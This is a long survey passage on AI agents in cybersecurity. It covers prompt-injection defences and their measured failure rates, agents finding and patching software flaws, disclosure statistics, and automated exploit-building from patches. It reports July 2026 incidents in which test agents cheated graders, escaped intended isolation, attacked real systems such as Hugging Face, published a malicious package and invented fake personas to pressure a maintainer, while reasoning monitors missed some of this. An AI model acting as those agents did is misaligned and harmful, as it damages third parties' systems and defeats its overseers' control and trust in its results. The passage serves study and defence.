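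| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The defence held, but the adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the fixed one. Progent also made the agent much less useful.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that did not leak in 15,000 attacks used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it. This kind of check works well for a known secret, but no simple program can recognise a misleading summary.

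Limits on actions have the same gap, because they don't stop false text from misleading a person. They also work less well when an action has to depend on outside text, as when a user asks an agent to add any meeting that an email proposes. The agent can ask the user to confirm, but people who see many such requests may start approving them without reading.

Training and limits therefore work best together, and both camps recommend combining them. OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out of accounts they don't need, give narrow instructions and read confirmation requests carefully. Anthropic adds probes that inspect outside text before the model acts on it. With these probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 4 scenarios of the Shade test, down from 13.

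An email assistant could use every layer. Training makes it less likely to obey a hidden instruction, permissions stop it from writing to unknown addresses, and the user confirms any action the assistant can't undo. If the trained model obeys 2% of injections and the permissions block 90% of the actions that attackers want, 0.2% of injections will get past both layers, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated. But an attacker who knows the permissions will choose an action they allow, such as forwarding a confidential file to the wrong colleague. The final test should therefore attack the complete product, and the attacker should know about every layer.

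## Finding and confirming software flaws with language-model agents

People who grade attacks on chatbots often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. A claimed software flaw is easier to check, because the person reporting it can write an input that triggers it, and anyone can run that input and see what happens. Language-model agents can check their own findings in the same way. In early 2024, language models mostly helped with single steps in finding flaws. By October 2025, agents had found flaws, confirmed them and written patches without human help, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence up to November 2026.

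### Running the exploit as the grader

In the online shop described earlier, the exploit was an order for minus one mug. A test program can place that order and check whether the total falls below zero. The check takes almost no effort to repeat, and its result doesn't depend on how convincingly someone explains the flaw. Security researchers call an input or procedure that demonstrates a flaw in this way a proof of vulnerability.

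Some flaws are easier to test for than others. Programs in languages such as C can read or write memory outside the space set aside for a piece of data. Standard checking tools stop the program as soon as this happens, so the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for. But if a chat program lets an outsider act as an administrator, nothing crashes, and the tester has to specify who should have that power.

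Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Roughly two thirds of the listed flaws that have an entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, are memory errors. This share may reflect both which projects Anthropic scanned and how easily a program can confirm memory errors.

A successful run shows that the input causes the failure, but not that an attacker could deliver that input or that the failure matters. The grader also checks only what it was built to check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret text, the flag. If the grader only compares the submitted text with the correct flag, an agent can pass by finding the flag somewhere else. Most of the agents in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, described below, had already obtained the correct flag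 by cheating.

### From target to report

In a review of 100 papers, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe security work as a cycle of inspecting evidence, forming hypotheses, running tools, reading the results and revising the plan. For someone running an agent, the work breaks down into nine steps:

1. **Choose a target.** Start with code that handles data from strangers and that many other systems rely on. Write down which machines and programs the agent may touch.
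2. **Contain the agent.** Give it a sealed copy of the software to attack, and check the seal before it starts.
3. **Map the inputs.** List every place where outside data enters, such as forms, files and network messages, and trace where the data goes. Anthropic gives some customers a tool that maps a codebase and another that picks out likely targets within it.
4. **Form a hypothesis.** It should be specific enough to be wrong, such as "the page for editing orders accepts negative quantities".
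5. **Write a test that triggers the flaw.** The agent runs the test, reads the output and revises. A failed test may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or only that the test is.
6. **Confirm it in a clean copy.** Someone else, or a fresh agent, installs the unmodified software and runs the test from the written instructions. This catches failures that the first agent caused itself, for example by switching off a safety check while experimenting.
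7. **Remove duplicates.** A hundred crashing inputs may all come from one missing check. Somebody also has to look for earlier reports and existing fixes.
8. **Rank what is left.** The rank depends on who could reach the flaw and what they would gain.
9. **Disclose it.** Send the maintainer, the person or team who looks after the software, a private report with the test, the affected version and preferably a proposed fix.

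Outside reviewers are especially useful for ranking flaws by severity. By May 2026, security firms and Anthropic's own staff had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but that only 1,094 were high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A team that trusted the model's ratings would have sent maintainers nearly 500 real but less serious flaws marked as urgent.

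The finder normally waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so users have time to update. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from its full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the description.

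### From fuzzing to agents

Before language models, fuzzing was one of the main automatic ways to find flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. Many fuzzers also keep any input that reaches new parts of the code and alter it further. Fuzzers are fast and require little knowledge of the program, but they may struggle to get past a check that random changes rarely satisfy, such as a password check.

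Fuzzing can find flaws on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues give a 2021 figure of 23,907 reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. Projects fixed 71% of the reported flaws within 90 days. A similar system for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, produced 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held contests to automate the rest of the work. In its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, programs had to find, prove and patch flaws on their own. Its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in 2025, brought in language models, and the organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. Planting flaws lets the organisers count how many each system misses, which is impossible with ordinary software because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so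 Lbath and colleagues treat such contests only as supporting evidence.

For real software, they recorded how much of the work people still did and what share of an agent's findings turned out to be genuine:

| Date | System | Human help during the search | Findings that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit | Some | 94% |
| June 2025 | XBOW | None | 72% of 886 closed reports |
| August 2025 | An agent for Android apps | None | 97% |
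| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| October 2026 | An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download | None | 94.5% |

These percentages aren't comparable across systems, because each system searched different software and different people judged the results. They also don't count missed flaws, so an agent that reports one obvious flaw and overlooks 99 others scores 100%. Mythos Preview's result is more impressive than its percentage suggests, since much of the code it searched had already been through years of expert review and fuzzing.

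Lbath and colleagues used Claude agents to collect and score most of the evidence, then reviewed every step of the resulting timeline themselves. In their first check, they agreed with the agents' rating of autonomy in only 10 of 16 cases, so they tightened the rules and had everything scored again. After that, they agreed on 90% of the steps they kept.

The ability to find flaws has also spread quickly. Lbath and colleagues cite a test of browser flaws in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Limiting access to the strongest models therefore gives defenders a head start of months.

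### Big Sleep, Glasswing and Daybreak

Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024. Lbath and colleagues count only 87 reports from it by October 2026, but 82 of them had led to fixes.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Together they found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

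Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's figures for May into a post on a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which makes it possible to compare them with November's:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings before outside review | 23,019 (Mythos Preview only) | 37,966 (all Claude models) |
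| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports that had led to a patch rose from 6% to 12%. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had explained in May that most reports were still within the 90-day window, that some projects issue patches without announcing them, and that maintainers were overloaded. Reports from May that were still open in November had passed that window, but many of the 5,087 reports were newer.

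By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2% to be real. This rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritises flaws that look serious. The rate also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. VulnCheck, a security company, questioned an earlier version of the rate after finding that Anthropic's public ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also cited Mythos's five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

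Both sets of figures can be right, since a duplicate report still describes a real flaw, but a maintainer gains nothing from the second report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) records that three of its totals fell in November, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of other Anthropic findings.

OpenAI's Daybreak effort includes a programme for open-source software, run with the security company Trail of Bits. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI promises that engineers will review findings before maintainers see them. In the first week, dozens of engineers using GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models found hundreds of bugs. They proposed 64 code changes and opened 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By November the programme had made 2,118 reports, and maintainers had fixed 24% of them.

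### False reports and overloaded maintainers

A false report can take as long to check as a true one. In 2025 only about 5% of the reports sent to curl were valid, whereas 97% of those sent to wolfSSL, an encryption library, were confirmed. If each report takes half an hour to check, finding one real flaw takes ten hours at curl's rate and 31 minutes at wolfSSL's. In 2026 curl's maintainer noted an improvement, with many good reports, though mostly about flaws of low or medium severity.

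Good reports cost time too. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. A high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks to patch on average. Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports led to a fix:

| Source of the reports | How they reach the maintainer | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Through the project's normal workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
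| Big Sleep | A few selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, through bug bounties | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

The gap between 25% and 5% suggests that outside review helps, although the reviewed and unreviewed findings may also differ in severity and age. Some maintainers had asked for the unreviewed findings. Developers fixed 26% of the reports from the Linux kernel's fuzzer within 90 days, so low fix rates for bulk reports predate language models.

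Owners who search their own code can get flaws fixed more easily because they don't have to persuade anyone else to act. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses in May, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. A team with a limited budget should therefore start with its own software. For other people's software, Lbath and colleagues advise sending only confirmed flaws, each with a proposed fix, and they want funders to pay for reviews and patches before more searching. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

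Waiting 90 days before publication makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. An older estimate put the chance that someone else would find a secretly held flaw at about 5.7% a year. Agents make this more likely. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

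### Flaws that a test can't settle

Some of the flaws that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic are in code that users can't normally reach. A test can trigger such a flaw by calling the faulty code directly, but an attacker couldn't. Maintainers may reasonably decline to fix it, or fix it later in case a future version exposes that code.

Some real flaws aren't triggered by any available test. They may depend on two events happening in a rare order, on hardware the tester doesn't own, or on a rule nobody wrote down. An agent that reports only what it can demonstrate will leave these flaws out. A sensible compromise is to send maintainers only proven flaws and keep a separate list of unproven suspicions for people on the team to read.

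Failing to find flaws doesn't show that code is safe. Anderson made this objection to tiger teams in 1972, and it applies equally to agents. A mathematical proof can rule out a kind of failure for every input it covers. One company reports that language models helped to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash on inputs up to a set size. Lbath and colleagues rate this report as weak evidence.

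### What the public records show

The CVE list of publicly known software flaws gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Entries from vendors and projects about their own software rose 2.8-fold, while entries from outsiders, such as researchers and bug bounties, rose 1.6-fold. The share of flaws rated high or critical grew from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. In software whose age is known, serious flaws at least ten years old were disclosed 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

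This timing fits the arrival of capable agents, but the records don't show how much of the increase is due to them. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of entries in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder, and most entries don't name any tool.

The speed of repair and attack has hardly changed. At the Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. For flaws that attackers are known to have used, the median time from a CVE entry to a listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations, which the data can't distinguish between. Defenders may be keeping up with more and worse flaws, or attackers may not yet be using agents widely or in ways the catalogues record.

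### The incidents of July 2026

Agents that look for flaws write and run attack code, so the people running them have to keep them away from other people's systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems. All three had switched off some of the safeguards that protect released models to measure what the models could do.

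| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | None | None | Open |
| Known extent | Parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems | 4 incidents in 7 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| How the testers found out | A security alert on 19 July | A review of old transcripts, begun on 23 July | A security alert on 28 July |

At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to agents trying to cheat on a test by finding its solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Some agents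 kept working for days after they had the correct flag because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

Other agents read the messages and declined to join in, but this did not stop the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

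OpenAI has since separated risky workloads from each other and from the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning during all training and testing with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

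After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, apart from a fourth, from January, that Anthropic had already identified. In each case the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

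Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

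AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

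### A containment checklist

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for partners that test its models with reduced safeguards. They suit anyone running an agent that looks for flaws:

1. Run the agent in an isolated environment with no internet access. Allow only the connection to the model itself, and keep the keys for that connection outside.
2. Check the isolation before every evaluation. Have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
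3. Confirm that the task has a solution within the rules and that the target is working.
4. List the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the instructions. Write "You should not access the internet", which remains valid if the isolation fails, instead of "You do not have internet access", which would then be false.
5. Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works. If it leaves the permitted scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

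Each precaution can fail. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. When Anthropic tried one of its new reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour.

The third rule is hard to follow when the agent searches real software, because nobody knows beforehand whether the software contains a flaw. The instructions should therefore make "nothing found" an acceptable answer and set a limit on time or cost. If the team also trains the agent, it should not reward a proof of vulnerability that the agent obtained by going outside the permitted scope.

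## Writing patches and checking that they work

Running the known exploit once against the patched program shows whether it still succeeds. It is much harder to show that no other input reaches the same flaw and that the patch broke nothing. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study in which about 12% of programmers' security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one.

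### The repair procedure

1. Reproduce the flaw by running the exploit on the exact version that the report names. If the run times out or the program fails to build, count the result as inconclusive. An agent that counts it as "exploit blocked" may later accept a patch that does nothing.
2. Find the cause, which may be far from the place where the program crashes.
3. Propose a change that corrects the cause, and leave unrelated edits out of it.
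4. Rebuild the program in a clean copy. Without this step, the exploit runs against the old version.
5. Rerun the exploit and variants of it. Then have a person or a fresh agent attack the patched program.
6. Run the project's ordinary tests, and compare the program's output on harmless inputs before and after the change.
7. Have a maintainer review the change.
8. Release it. Add the exploit to the project's public tests only after users have had time to update, because it shows attackers how to trigger the flaw.

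If a check fails, go back to step 2, and keep every exploit found so far as a test for later patches.

Agents often skip step 2. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a program calls a function with many arguments, mruby is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the packing code, mruby sometimes didn't do this and crashed later, in the code that reads the list. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a check where mruby crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still crash mruby, and others could run with the wrong arguments and return wrong answers without warning.

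### A second path to the same flaw

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch that left a gap open for more than nine years. Plexus-utils, a library used in building Java software, unpacks archives, which are single files that contain many others. Each file's name determines where it is unpacked, and a malicious name could place a file outside the folder the user had chosen.

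The 2016 patch worked out each file's full destination and rejected it unless it began with the path of the chosen folder. Suppose that folder is /shop/photos:

| Destination of the file | Begins with "/shop/photos"? | What the patched program does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| /shop/photos/mug.jpg | Yes | Writes the file | Write it |
| /shop/prices.txt | No | Rejects it | Reject it |
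| /prices.txt | No | Rejects it | Reject it |
| /shop/photos-private/mug.jpg | Yes | Writes the file | Reject it |

The patch compared characters instead of whole folder names, so it let files into any neighbouring folder whose name began with the right folder's name. If the right folder was "/shop/photos", for example, files could also go into "/shop/photos-private". In 2025 the developers changed the rule to require a slash after the folder's path, which excludes "/shop/photos-private".

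The 2016 patch blocked the known exploit and would have blocked variants that targeted folders higher up the tree, so neither would have exposed this gap. Tests that used only harmless archives would have passed. A fresh attack on the patched program would be most likely to find the gap, because the attacker can read the new rule and look for a forbidden destination that satisfies it. A reviewer could also have found it by asking what else begins with those characters.

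Patches often block the original exploit but leave the program open to a different one. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent patch 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs while another attacked each patch. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after a patch had blocked the original. The final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of exploits that the official fixes also block, compared with 78.1% for an agent that patched once and stopped. They also blocked 62.5% of a set of exploits that still worked after the official fixes, compared with 42.1% for the agent that patched once.

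### What each check catches and misses

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | Code that doesn't compile | Mistakes in what the code does |
| Rerunning the known exploit | A patch that doesn't stop the reported attack | Other routes to the flaw |
| Running variants made by a fuzzer | A patch that is too narrow | Variants the fuzzer never tries, and failures that cause no crash |
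| Attacking the patched program afresh | A new rule with a gap in it | Gaps the attacker doesn't find in the time allowed |
| The project's own tests | Damage to features that have tests | Damage to features that don't |
| Comparing output on harmless inputs | Silent changes in behaviour | Changes that those inputs don't reveal |
| Review by a maintainer | A fix in the wrong place, or one that breaks an unwritten rule | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

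Many repair agents use only three of these checks. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), for example, rebuilds the program, reruns the known exploit and runs the project's tests, then stops at the first patch that passes all three.

Shen and colleagues measured how much this leaves out. They gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs and used fuzzers to generate many harmless inputs and variants of each exploit. A patch counted as a solution only if it blocked every variant, passed the project's tests and, on the harmless inputs, produced the same output as a reference patch the researchers had prepared by hand.

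| Agent | Blocked the known exploit | Blocked all variants | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a team that looked only at known exploits would think it was much better at patching. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

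These tasks are harder than average because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that agents couldn't reuse fixes remembered from training. On an older benchmark without this precaution, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own.

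Of the 81 Codex patches that blocked the known exploit but failed another check, 41 only guarded the place where the program crashed. Some agents' patches did more damage. One agent stopped an overflow in a network-analysis tool by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections, a feature that people use.

Comparing outputs caught 18 Codex patches that had passed every other check, and a manual review confirmed that all 18 were wrong. Still, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check, including this one, left part of the flaw's cause in place. A team fixing a new flaw has no reference patch to compare against. It can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but a person then has to decide which differences were intended.

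### PatchAgent and FLAWED

Two studies have seemingly conflicting results on how well language models write patches. In *PatchAgent*, Yu, Guo and colleagues report that their agent repaired 164 of 178 real flaws (92%). 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26% of patches in its FLAWED study were clean fixes. 1Password is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in how people see security risks, but it has published the patches and the software used to grade them.

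| | PatchAgent | FLAWED |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 178 in C and C++ programs, mostly memory errors | 6 in widely used software such as Linux and Chrome, chosen because their fixes were complex |
| Models | Five GPT-4 and Claude 3 models from 2024 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Information | An input that triggers the flaw, and a crash report | Descriptions of mixed accuracy, some with the wrong cause or fix |
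| What the percentage counts | Flaws that at least one model repaired, with up to 15 rounds per model | Individual patches |
| Definition of success | The known exploit fails and the tests pass | Every known route is closed, with no unwanted change in behaviour |
| Result | 92% for all models together, 85% for the best one | 26% |

FLAWED used newer and stronger models, so the difference in models can't explain the gap. Wrong information explains only a small part of it. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with carefully checked information and fell to 15% with wrong information.

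The different definitions of success probably matter more. In Shen and colleagues' test, 97% of the Codex patches blocked the known exploit, but 59% passed every check. By 1Password's count, another 20.1% of patches closed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input, and the remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. PatchAgent's tests might have missed some of the changes to unrelated behaviour.

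Repeated attempts also favour PatchAgent. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one good patch 99% of the time, though real attempts aren't independent. The extra attempts help only if a check can pick out the good patch. PatchAgent's own checks rejected 33,336 of its patches. Of these, about 45% had syntax errors, 49% did not stop the exploit, and 6% broke a test.

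The flaws differed too. PatchAgent fixed all 30 null-pointer and arithmetic errors it was given, which often need only one extra check, whereas the official fixes for the flaws in FLAWED changed several files, functions or routes through the code. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that runs whatever expression it receives. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the input, but the correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as closing the flaw were fragile in this way, including some of the clean fixes.

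FLAWED's percentages are uncertain because language models did the grading. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had each patch graded by the model that wrote it, in a fresh session, and by the other model, then averaged the two results. flyingpenguin's security blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) objects that, by the paper's own account, this grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the share of clean fixes may be even lower than 26%, but graders that miss so much may also misjudge good patches. Success also varied widely among the six flaws, so the average is a poor guide to any other flaw.

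1Password later added that its cost limits and default settings may have held the agents back, according to feedback it had received. Anthropic advised the researchers to verify patches by running code instead of inspecting it, and to keep experts as the final reviewers. PatchAgent's result shows that an agent can usually patch a simple memory error well enough to pass basic checks. A team with a complicated flaw should expect to reject most of what an agent proposes.

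### Improving the agent without retraining the model

Running the exploit can also show how to improve the agent. A repair agent consists of a model and a harness, which is everything around the model, including its instructions, tools, notes and limits on what it does. Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, describe a way to rebuild the harness automatically for each model while the model's weights stay fixed. One round works as follows:

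1. The model tries to repair 24 known flaws, twice each.
2. A program rebuilds the software with each patch in a fresh environment and reruns the exploit. It also tries variants and ordinary sample inputs, so that a patch that only hides the known crash fails.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the main experiments, reads the records of all the attempts and works out why some failed.
4. It writes two alternative plans, each with up to six edits to the harness.
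5. A filter removes edits that name files or functions from the developers' fixes, which the stronger model has read. Another check runs any new tools to see whether they work.
6. The old and new harnesses both run on 40 other flaws. The system keeps the better plan only if it beats the old harness by enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, and does so again on fresh runs.

The last step rejected the plans in 17 of the 22 rounds for the two Gemma models. Some of those plans would have made the agent much worse.

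The table shows the share of flaws repaired before and after, on three benchmarks from which the system had not learned:

| Model | SEC-bench (200 flaws) | CyberGym-E2E (41 flaws) | PatchBench (53 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8% → 40.8% | 4.9% → 17.1% | 0.0% → 10.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% → 77.7% | 40.2% → 70.7% | 5.3% → 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% → 91.8% | 58.7% → 73.9% | 16.0% → 28.3% |

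Each model needed different help. Gemma-4-31B kept rereading the same code, and 45% of its attempts ran out of steps or time before it submitted a patch. Its new harness made it write down a hypothesis before each command and interrupted it when it repeated itself, which cut that share to 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B damaged files with clumsy edits, so it got a better editing tool.

The smallest model, Gemma-4-E4B, tended to give up without checking its work. In one case it guarded a faulty line in GPAC, a media program, but left a second path to the same error a few lines below. It then reran the exploit four times without rebuilding the program, so it was testing the old version. Its new harness included a tool that rebuilds the program and reruns the exploit in one step, and the model was instructed not to finish until the tool reported a fix. With this harness, the tool showed that the crash remained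 after the model's first edit, and the model then found the second path and closed it.

Lbath and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights. It took 1,408 training attempts to bring Gemma-4-31B to the level that the new harness reached after 190. It did not significantly improve Gemma-4-E4B, because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from, but its failed attempts still leave records that a stronger model can read.

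The method doesn't help every model. When Gemma-4-31B improved its own harness, it gained only 6.5 percentage points. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which already repaired 87.5% of SEC-bench, gained nothing from improving its own, and the harness built for it made GPT-OSS-120B worse by 12.2 points. SEC-bench accepts any patch that builds and stops the known exploit, so some of the patches behind the 91.8% score may be incomplete. The model with that score solved only 28.3% of the PatchBench tasks.

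### The race between patching and exploiting

Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions to work out how to attack anyone who has not yet updated. An incomplete patch is worse, because it also points them to code that may still be open to attack by another route.

This comparison used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models could automate it with their safeguards off. Given 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without having the source code. Each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000.

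Defenders are slower. For the Firefox flaws, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in the public source code and the release of an updated browser. Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. The tests covered only part of an attack, though. The Firefox exploits ran against only the browser's JavaScript engine, and a real attacker must also find targets and avoid detection.

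By November 2026, an attacker was doing this against real targets. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google found the system on the attacker's exposed server, along with data taken from victims. The system continually compared popular web applications before and after each patch, used language models to draft exploits for likely flaws, and ran the exploits without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google has also seen both state-linked and criminal groups adopt systems of several cooperating agents.

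These reports don't include a success rate for the system's exploits, and the server also held conventional attack tools, so some of the thefts may not have involved the system. But other cases were similarly fast. Researchers used language models to build working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of the flaws' disclosure. A campaign that probably also used language models began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations.

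Developers should therefore keep the time between a public code change and an installable update as short as they can. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Faster releases can still include the automatic checks. PatchAgent took about 30 to 45 minutes per repair on average, most of it spent on checking, and Shen and colleagues ran their fuzzers for only 20 minutes per flaw. Review by a maintainer is harder to speed up, so it helps to arrange a reviewer before the patch becomes public.

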